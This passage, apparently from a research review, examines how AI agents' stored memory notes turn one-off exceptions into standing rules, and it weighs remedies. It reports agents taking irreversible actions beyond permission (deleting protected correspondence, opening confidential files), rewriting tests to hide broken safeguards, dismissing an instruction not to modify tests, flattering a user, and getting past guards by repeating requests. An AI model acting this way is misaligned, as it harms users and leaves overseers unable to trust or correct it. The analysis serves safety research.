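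For the last study, the team designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly improved, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. The study had so few participants that it could have missed a moderate gain in accuracy, and logs of a single task differ from notes kept for months. But an exception note, like those logs, is a reasonable-sounding account of something the reader did not see.

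### What the wording reveals

Liang and colleagues audited the wording of 599 permission notes from five Claude models. A judge model rated each note, and the user's original instruction in its context, on a five-level scale from permission for one action on one occasion (level 0) to general permission that covers even irreversible actions affecting other people (level 4). The median instruction was at level 1 and the median note at level 3. The judge rated 93.0% of the notes broader than the instruction, by 2.05 levels on average. Two other models, used as a check, came within one level of its ratings on at least 94% of the notes.

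A person who compared these notes with the original instructions would probably have found most of the notes too broad, but a notes file seldom includes those instructions. Someone who reads only "prefers decisive action without confirmation prompts" can't tell that the user was talking about a to-do file. With that note in memory, Sonnet 4.6 canceled what looked like a duplicate appointment without comparing the two bookings. They belonged to different people, and the one it canceled was the last appointment before an enrollment deadline.

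The audit also compared the ratings with what agents did. Notes at level 4 led to unsafe actions in 86.0% of episodes, and notes at level 2 or below in 79.1%. Only Sonnet 4.6 had average rates that high, so these figures probably describe that model more than the others. The difference between a broad note and a fairly narrow one, which a reviewer would naturally look for, had little effect on behavior. But a note at level 2 may still be broader than the instruction behind it, so the result doesn't show that a perfectly worded note would do as much harm.

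A reviewer can therefore use the wording to find bad notes, but not to clear the rest. If a note lets the agent delete anything without asking, that is a good reason to remove it. If a note limits this permission to scratch files, that is only weak evidence that it is safe, because the agent may interpret the permission more broadly. This is consistent with the finding that notes without standing rules did less harm, because one rating measures how many actions a note covers and the other measures whether it sets a standing rule. For example, "Never ask before deleting scratch files" covers few actions but is still a standing rule.

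Notes that a safety reviewer would have no reason to examine can also have harmful effects. After a conversation with a user whose best friend had moved abroad, Opus 4.8 recorded in a note that the user had stopped showing people their knitting after feeling "picked apart", and advised against evaluating what the user shared. In a later session, the model had to choose the better of two poems, one of them by the user. It chose the other poem in all 40 trials without memory, but chose the user's poem in all four trials with the note.

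### Twelve notes that each look harmless

Even if a reviewer judged each note correctly, the notes could be dangerous together. The table extends the invented dry-run example to 12 notes written over several months.

| Note in the agent's memory | Why a reviewer would pass it |
|---|---|
| Skipped the dry run on the test table for orders. No problem. | The table held no real data. |
| Skipped the dry run on a new table. No problem. | The table was empty. |
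| Added an index to the product table without a dry run. | An index speeds up searches and leaves the data alone. |
| Reran this morning's script without a second dry run. | The script had just passed one. |
| Lead engineer waived the dry run for today's urgent fix. | Someone with authority approved it. |
| Fixed 90 product descriptions without a dry run. The nightly backup could restore them. | The change was small and easy to undo. |
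| Fixed 60 customer addresses without a dry run. The nightly backup could restore them. | The backup held the old addresses. |
| Corrected 20 payment references without a dry run. The nightly backup could restore them. | No amounts changed. |
| A dry run locks the payments table for 20 minutes. Avoid during business hours. | A locked table would stop customers from paying. |
| The server for dry runs is usually down on Fridays. | Knowing this saves a failed attempt. |
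| Large updates are safest in batches of fewer than 100 rows. | An error in one batch can stop the rest. |
| Backups now run only on Sundays, to leave weeknights free for reports. | Someone else made this decision, and it doesn't mention dry runs. |

Suppose a user asks the agent on a Friday afternoon to recalculate 45,000 payments. According to the notes, the agent should avoid a dry run during business hours, the server is probably down anyway, and large updates should be split into batches of fewer than 100 rows. The notes also list three changes of that size that went through without a dry run. The agent could run 500 batches of 90 payments, each no larger than a change it has already made safely. It skipped the dry run for those small changes because there was a nightly backup, but the latest backup is now five days old.

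Together, the notes imply that a change of any size to any table can go ahead without a dry run, although no single note contains that policy. Nobody has tested whether a real agent would combine them this way, but a reviewer who approved each note as it appeared would never have had the chance to object to the policy.

Finding such a combination is much harder than checking each note on its own. Here the main trouble comes from three notes, one about a small change, one about batches and one about backups. Twelve notes contain 220 possible groups of three. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, tracked the instruction files for coding agents in 1,867 repositories and found that the median file held 39 instructions, enough for 9,139 groups of three. Only 0.9% of instructions recorded the reason for adding them. Without a reason such as "the nightly backup could restore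 them", a reviewer cannot tell that a change in the backups matters.

Chakrabarti also explains that testing instructions one at a time can mislead when two instructions do the same job. Removing either one changes nothing, so each looks unnecessary, but removing both causes a failure. A full audit would have to test every combination, which means 4,096 tests for 12 instructions and about 550 billion for 39. Similarly, deleting the exception note about product descriptions might not change the agent's behavior, because the note about customer addresses supports the same shortcut.

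The MemoSync software checks for entries that conflict or are out of date, and might flag the contradiction between Sunday and nightly backups. It would be less likely to flag the advice about batches, which doesn't contradict anything.

The severance case that Al-Tawaha and colleagues describe has a similar structure. Someone had authorized both payments, and only the merged summary led to an unauthorized promise. Searching the record for a mistake may not help either, because the guards that Tian and colleagues studied broke a rule after histories with no faulty step.

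### Alarms from agents and monitors

Agents could help by warning people themselves, but none of the file-based agents that Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested flagged its own unsafe behavior. An agent that skips a check also misses the evidence it would need to report a problem. For instance, when Sonnet 4.6 changed the login setting in Liang and colleagues' study, it never opened the file that described the danger.

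Agents sometimes see the problem and go ahead anyway. Working with its notes from ten test repairs, Opus 4.7 noticed the bug in a permission check but still rewrote the test to accept it. Asking the agent afterward is not very reliable. One developer in the *MemoSync* interviews asked an agent why it had ignored a stored instruction, and the agent apologized, promised to fix the mistake and then made it again.

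Al-Tawaha and colleagues also built a separate monitor for their office assistants. Before the assistant answers a request, the monitor compares the people and details in the request with those in the retrieved entries, and checks the entries' age and similarity. If it predicts a violation, the system can drop the suspicious entries, answer without memory or send the request for verification.

The monitor's recall, the share of violations it caught, was 0.970 for the medical practice and 0.984 for the university registrar. Its precision, the share of alarms that were correct, was much lower. The researchers report this through the F1 score, which combines the two:

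F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The monitor scored 0.692 at the medical practice and 0.573 at the registrar, better than the six other monitors tested. Working backward gives precisions of roughly 54% and 40%, so for every ten violations it caught, the monitor raised about nine false alarms at the medical practice and 15 at the registrar.

False alarms would be a bigger burden in ordinary use, where violations are rarer than in these tests. If a quarter of the medical test requests led to violations, the monitor must have flagged about 28% of the harmless ones. If only one request in 100 leads to a violation in daily work, 1,000 requests would produce about 280 alarms, only ten of them correct. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take more than 23 hours. Most people would start dismissing alarms long before the end, or tell the system to stop asking, which is how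 the permission notes in Liang and colleagues' experiment began.

Even these figures may be too favorable. The researchers scored the monitor against their judge model's labels, and a person who reviewed a sample from the registrar agreed with only 29% of the labels that attributed a violation to memory. If that rate also held in the monitor's test data, only about one in nine registrar alarms identified a real problem.

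The monitor also works better on some notes than others. It can detect that a retrieved entry concerns a different patient from the one in the request, but "Dry runs are rarely needed" names no person or table, so there is no mismatch to detect. Al-Tawaha and colleagues did not test the monitor on file-based agents. If an agent loads its whole file every time, an alarm about what it has retrieved gives little information about the particular request.

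### Testing the agent with and without its notes

A company could also have a model read the notes, but research on training data suggests that this is difficult. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked models to read samples of a dataset and predict whether training another model on it would increase a particular kind of misbehavior, such as flattery. The correct answer was yes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Fable 5 51.0%, no better than guessing.

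A forecasting system designed for the task reached 69.7%. It combined a more structured reading of the data with the results of earlier training runs and the target model's behavior before training. Some of the datasets consisted of flawed examples that had each passed a safety monitor, much like notes that each pass a reviewer. Training changes a model's weights and notes don't, so this is only an analogy, but in both cases it is hard to predict what a model will learn from a text.

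The alternative is to observe the agent on the same tasks with and without its notes, as Liang and colleagues did. They chose tasks on which the notes did not change the right action, so any increase in harmful actions had to come from the notes. The comparison without notes is essential because GPT-5.6 hid broken safeguards in 36% of episodes even without them, compared with 96% when it had its notes from test repairs.

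This kind of test can detect a dangerous combination of notes even if nobody has worked out which notes produce it. In the dry-run example, testers could ask for the 45,000 payments on a simulated Friday and see whether the agent does a dry run. They would have to check what happened, because a result can look normal. When agents in Liang and colleagues' study hid a fault, 79% of the altered tests kept the same call and changed the expected answer, and another 20% used an input that avoided the fault. After ten repairs, no Claude model hid a fault by deleting a test. A reviewer who checked only that every test was still there and passing would have found nothing wrong.

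Testing takes much more work than reading the notes. Someone has to write realistic tasks with a hidden problem and build a safe copy of the system for the agent to act on. Ten trials with the note and ten without were enough to detect the large effect in the $1.2 million payment run, but smaller effects require many more. In everyday scenarios, Fable 5's unsafe-action rate was 1.3% without memory and 4.8% with its own notes. Detecting a difference of that size four times out of five would take nearly 400 trials in each condition. Testers would also have to repeat the work as the notes changed, using a fixed set of tasks and saved copies of the memory, as in the trigger-probe method.

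A test also covers only the situations its designers thought of, and reading the notes can help them think of more. Someone who read the advice about batches might wonder what would happen with a very large update and add that case to the tests. If the agent failed, the testers would have to find the notes responsible. When several notes support the same shortcut, removing one at a time could leave the agent's behavior unchanged, so the testers would also need to remove related notes in groups.

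None of this has been tested on long histories from real work. Liang and colleagues used notes from at most 15 scripted sessions and loaded them automatically. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built much longer histories, but from invented office records and old company emails rather than an agent's account of its own exceptions. The nine developers in the week-long *MemoSync* trial worked on real projects, but the researchers studied how they managed the agent's memory and did not test whether the memory made the agent less safe.

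No one seems to have compared how an agent behaves on high-stakes tasks with and without a notes file it built up over months of ordinary use. Nor does anyone seem to have asked people to read such a file and predict the result, which would directly measure whether they would notice. Many companies already have suitable files. To run the experiment, they would need to remove private information, write the tasks, and give the agent a copy of their systems where a mistake would do no damage.

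## What keeps an exception from becoming a rule

Developers can intervene when an agent writes a note, when the memory system stores or retrieves it, and when the agent acts on it. Some remedies limit the harm from a single broad note, while others stop many small exceptions from adding up. Researchers have measured several remedies that apply when the agent acts, but they have mostly only proposed remedies for how agents write notes.

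### Writing a note that keeps its conditions

Liang and colleagues suggest training models to record the task, the occasion and who gave permission, instead of turning one request into a standing rule. They did not test this. With an expiry date added, the dry-run note "skipped, no problem" could become:

> March 3: I skipped the dry run when adding a column to orders_test, a copy that holds no customer data. Nobody approved this. The command ran without an error, but nobody has checked the table since. This note covers only that change and expires on March 10. All other changes still need a dry run.

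The table's name and contents show why the skip carried little risk. "Nobody approved this" keeps a later session from mistaking the agent's decision for permission, and the next sentence limits "no problem" to what the agent knew. These details make the note longer, and Claude Code loads about 4,000 words of its own notes, enough for about 70 like this one.

Recording the details of an exception may not be enough if the note also contains a general rule. After deleting a scheduled job, Opus 4.7 wrote a note that named the occasion and quoted the user's words, "you don't need to confirm with me on this". But the note began with an instruction not to ask before irreversible actions. With this note, the agent deleted 11 years of protected correspondence in all ten trials. Another of Opus 4.7's notes recorded that the first session had involved deleting a migration file, but added that the user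 would ask for caution when they wanted it. In all ten trials with that note, the agent removed a step that restricted access to stored files, which opened confidential case files to every reader on the account.

Leaving out the general sentence may therefore matter more than adding details. This fits the earlier finding that Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely much less often when its notes contained no standing rule. Liang and colleagues asked agents to keep a note about the user "to help them in future sessions", which may also encourage such rules. Asking only for a record of what happened would be an easy change to test.

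Developers could also give later sessions the original transcript. Liang and colleagues tested Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 with transcripts and with notes, across 58 combinations of model and scenario type. Transcripts led to fewer unsafe actions in 57 of them. In scenarios with a single item, the unsafe-action rate with notes was 4 to 20 times the rate with transcripts. But transcripts are much longer, and in batch tasks they led to about as much harm as notes.

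### Recording the checks as well

In the urn model, the average drift disappears if the agent records dry runs as reliably as skips. Recording half of its dry runs would halve the initial drift.

Recording every dry run as well as every skip would soon fill the memory. An agent that skips one dry run in 20 would write 95 routine entries for every 100 changes. The agent could instead keep a running count: "Last 100 changes: 5 skips and 95 dry runs, 2 of which found a fault." This takes one line and shows how often dry runs find faults, which a list of harmless skips does not. It is unknown whether a model would give that line as much weight as 95 separate entries.

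The closest experiment is on refusals. Zhao and colleagues let agents gather experience from harmless tasks and 50 harmful ones, and controlled whether the memory contained refusals of the harmful tasks, completions, or some of each. When the agent had completed every harmful task in memory, GPT-4o became steadily more willing to carry out other harmful requests on the web. Including refusals in memory largely prevented this, even when some harmful tasks had been completed.

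The refusals also lowered GPT-4o's success on harmless tasks, which suggests it had begun to refuse legitimate requests. An agent that reads mostly about dry runs might likewise do them when they aren't needed. That would be a less serious fault, since an unnecessary dry run takes 20 minutes but the work still gets done.

Balanced records mainly help with build-up. They don't narrow the scope of a note worded "just proceed", although a count of faults found might make an agent less likely to accept that "dry runs are rarely needed".

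### Expiry dates, short memories and resets

An expiry date is safer if a program deletes the note on that day, because an agent may not notice that the note is out of date, as happened when the office assistant used an old postal code. Renewal should also require new evidence. Each of Mulloy's waivers of the O-ring launch constraint covered a single flight, but he kept issuing new ones.

A memory that keeps only the latest items soon drops each one. In tests by Al-Tawaha and colleagues, the violation rate stayed low and roughly flat with such a memory, but rose with designs that searched widely through old material. The researchers argue that wider retrieval makes an agent more useful, but did not measure how much usefulness was lost with the short memory. An agent with a short memory might, for example, forget that a dry run last spring caught a serious fault in the payments table.

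A short memory can even speed up the drift if the agent records only its skips. Suppose the urn's 19 "check" balls are notes about past dry runs, and the memory has room for only 20 notes. Each new skip then pushes out a note about a dry run, and the chance of skipping reaches 50% after nine skips instead of 18. The average wait is

20/1 + 20/2 + … + 20/9 ≈ 57 tasks

compared with 84 for the memory that could grow. Recording dry runs too removes the average drift, but a small memory remains unstable. If each new entry replaces an old one at random, the memory will eventually hold only one kind of note. The expected share of skips stays at 5% throughout, so one agent in 20 ends up skipping every dry run.

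Developers could instead restore the memory to its starting state at regular intervals. If they reset the original urn every 20 tasks, the chance of reaching 18 skips before the next reset is less than one in 100 million. Resets are therefore very effective against slow build-up, at least in this model. They are much less effective against one broad note, because an agent that writes "just proceed" after its first task can follow that note for the next 19 tasks.

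A reset also erases refusals, so a repeated request gets another chance to succeed. Tian and colleagues sent their guard models the same restricted request in ten fresh sessions. When each session also contained a similar item that the guard could correctly approve, Qwen3.5-4B carried out the restricted request at least once in 45% of cases, compared with 7% without the similar item. Even if a request has only a 5% chance of succeeding on each try, the chance that it succeeds at least once in 14 independent tries is about 51%.

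A record of refused requests, kept outside the agent's memory, would let the system recognize a repeated request after a reset.

### Retrieving a note only where it fits

Similarity can be the wrong test for retrieving exceptions, because the closest matches are also the precedents most likely to mislead the agent. A refund that a manager approved looks very relevant to a similar one that nobody approved, but the manager's approval applies only to the first refund.

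A system could also check whether the note applies before showing it to the model. In the dry-run example, it could store the table's name and the expiry date as separate fields, and a program could compare them with the new task. While working on payments, the agent would never see the note about orders_test, so it could not interpret the note too broadly. This would hold however many such notes the system stored. Liang and colleagues propose storing each memory with its scope, but do not report testing this either.

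Strict matching would hide some useful notes. A lesson from orders_test might also apply to another test table. Setting the field to "test tables" would cover both, but someone would have to keep a list of test tables and update it when one began to hold real data. The agent should not set the field by itself, since it could write "all tables" there as easily as in a note.

A system can also limit how many entries it retrieves, since the agents Zhao and colleagues tested were safer when they read fewer entries. This limit restrains build-up, but one broad note can still be among the few the agent reads.

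Skill libraries need their own check, because a stored procedure can leave out a safety step without any note recording the omission. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. For example, an agent might write a tool for unpacking archive files in the first task, then use it in the second on an archive built to place files outside the intended folder. Across eight models, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks. In nearly half of these failures, the tool was sound but the agent used it without the checks the new situation required.

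The researchers propose scanning each new tool before storing it and having another model check it whenever an agent reuses it. They did not test this proposal, but their results suggest the scan alone would miss many failures.

### Telling the agent that its notes are not rules

Shao and colleagues tested a prompt that told agents the retrieved memories were "for reference only" and that they had to make their own decisions based on the current context. The table shows the results for the coding agent, whose memory had weakened its refusals, and for the 40 cases with a misleading record of past success.

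| Measure | Without memory | With memory | With memory and the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful code requests that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Harmful code requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Unsafe choices in the 40 cases | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |

The two-sentence instruction removed a little over a third of the increase in successful harmful requests, and a little over a quarter of the damage on the other two measures. That is a good result for such a short instruction, but the agents still made unsafe choices in more than half of the 40 cases. Because the instruction applies to everything in memory, it could reduce harm from one note or from many, but it could also lead an agent to discount correct notes.

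Work by Zhao and colleagues suggests why general instructions have a limited effect. They studied Qwen3-32B with an attribution method, which estimates how much each part of a prompt contributes to a model's output. Stored experience kept a strong influence through all the model's layers, but when they replaced it with extra general instructions of the same length, the influence of those instructions faded in the later layers. The extra instructions did not mention memory, so a warning about the notes themselves might keep more of its influence.

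Agents can also explain away an instruction. In one coding task from Liang and colleagues, the prompt told Sonnet 5 not to modify the tests. When the agent had a note from its earlier test repairs, it called this instruction boilerplate and deleted the part of the test that was blocking its work.

A specific instruction, such as "check whether this table holds customer data", may work better than a general warning about old notes. Shao and colleagues also hid malicious code in software projects from the internet and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. Qwen3-235B refused 7.3% of them. When the prompt told it to assess each project's safety first and refuse if it found a problem, it refused 69.0%. The tasks are too different to compare this result directly with that of the memory prompt.

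### Showing the status of each item

A system can tell the agent an item's current status instead of asking it to check. When Tian and colleagues wrote each item's current status beside it, at least 87% of the precedent's effect disappeared in every model they tested. In the dry-run example, the system could write "production, dry run required" beside the payments table's name wherever it appears.

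The researchers present this more as a way to locate the fault than as a cure, because the label gives the guard the answer it was supposed to work out. They also tested five fixes that developers could apply without retraining the guard.

| Fix | How it works | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status lookup | A tool reports each item's true status | Removed most of the effect across six models | An extra step for each item; two models completed fewer ordinary tasks |
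| Fresh judgment | The same model judges the item again without the history | Removed most of the effect across seven models, but none in granite-4.2-8B | An extra model call for each approval; more questions to the user |
| Deletion test | The system blocks an approval that changes when it deletes a few earlier items | Worked in all four models tested | Extra model calls for each approval |
| Someone else's decision | The history presents the guard's earlier approval as another party's | Worked in six of seven models | Someone must rewrite the history; no benefit on a new type of task |
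| Reminder | The prompt tells the guard to check each item's status | Worked in one of two tests | More questions to the user |

All five fixes deal with a guard that applies one correct exception too broadly. The deletion test might also catch build-up if it removed groups of related entries at once.

A system with access to an item's true status can also block the action itself, as Tian and colleagues point out. For Claude Code, a developer could write a hook that rejects any change to a production table unless a dry run has succeeded in the past hour. The hook would work regardless of the content or number of the notes. If an agent makes five changes a day and three in ten involve test tables, the hook would require an average of 3.5 dry runs a day, or 70 minutes. The developer would also have to identify the production tables correctly and prevent the agent from editing the hook.

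### Training on contrasting cases

Tian and colleagues also trained their guards to remove the fault, using a method they call paired decision distillation. In distillation, one model learns to imitate another, the teacher. The researchers chose Qwen3.8-27B as the teacher because earlier approvals hardly affected it. They gave it 384 queues, each with one restricted item and one similar item that it could correctly approve. Each queue had a mirror copy in which the restriction was lifted, so the right decision on the same record depended on its status.

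The other guards then learned to reproduce the teacher's decisions at four points in each queue. Training adjusted only a small set of added weights. The table gives the share of episodes without a violation after a correct precedent, for five of the 11 trained guards.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 47.1% | 100.0% |
| Nemotron-Cascade-2 | 52.1% | 100.0% |
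| GLM-4.7-Flash | 67.2% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 69.8% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 76.6% | 100.0% |

The other six also reached at least 99.9%. All 11 still approved the permitted look-alikes at least as often as before, so they had not simply learned to refuse. Training all the versions in the study took about 63 hours of GPU time. A trained guard needs no extra text or model calls.

The contrast between the two items was essential. When the researchers left the permitted look-alike out of the training queues, training lowered granite-4.2-8B's safe rate from 81.8% to 42.1%. The choice of teacher also mattered. Three guards trained on the actions of Nemotron-3.5, the most affected model, had safe rates below 40%.

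For most of the guards, the benefit carried over to two types of task that the training had not included, approving timesheets and sending out maintenance crews, but it did not for Nemotron-Cascade-2 or Jais-3-7B. The method also requires access to a model's weights, which companies that rent a closed model do not have. It addresses exceptions within one session, not notes from earlier sessions.

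A developer could try the same approach on saved notes by training an agent on pairs of tasks where a note about a test table applies to the first task but not the second. Liang and colleagues make the related proposal that models should learn to treat remembered preferences as evidence rather than instructions when the stakes are high.

### What NASA changed

After Challenger, NASA redesigned the booster joint to limit how far it could open and added a third O-ring. It also created a safety office at headquarters with its own associate administrator. The new joint dealt with that fault, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board later found that the safety staff still depended on the shuttle program for much of their funding. By then NASA had granted more than 3,000 waivers for parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle. It had left over a third of them unreviewed for ten years, and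 without expiry dates they had become much like standing rules.

The board recommended an independent engineering authority that alone could grant waivers from technical requirements. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA set up a similar authority and later divided it among engineering, safety and medical officials outside the program's chain of command.

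An early test came in 2006, at the review before the shuttle's second flight after Columbia. Foam had again broken off the fuel tank during the first flight, and NASA had grounded the shuttle for most of the following year. The chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, voted against flying because of the remaining foam risk. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They did not appeal, because the crew could take refuge on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. The flight returned safely.

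In 1986 the official responsible for the launch never learned of the engineers' objections, whereas in 2006 the administrator heard objections to a launch and had to reject them openly. The reform therefore reduced structural secrecy, but it did not stop NASA from flying with a known departure from its requirements.

The shuttle's record after the Columbia accident is weak evidence of whether the reforms made it safer. It flew 22 more times without losing a crew, which is consistent with any risk of disaster up to about 13% per flight. After the reforms that followed Challenger, it flew 87 times without a loss before the Columbia accident.

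A company could copy the arrangement by pairing the hook with an engineer who is not waiting for the change, and letting only that engineer waive a dry run. A broad note would then have no effect without the engineer's approval. If each request listed the waivers the agent had already received, the engineer could also see exceptions building up. The agent would have to wait for an answer, though, and at night or on a weekend the wait could easily be longer than the dry run.
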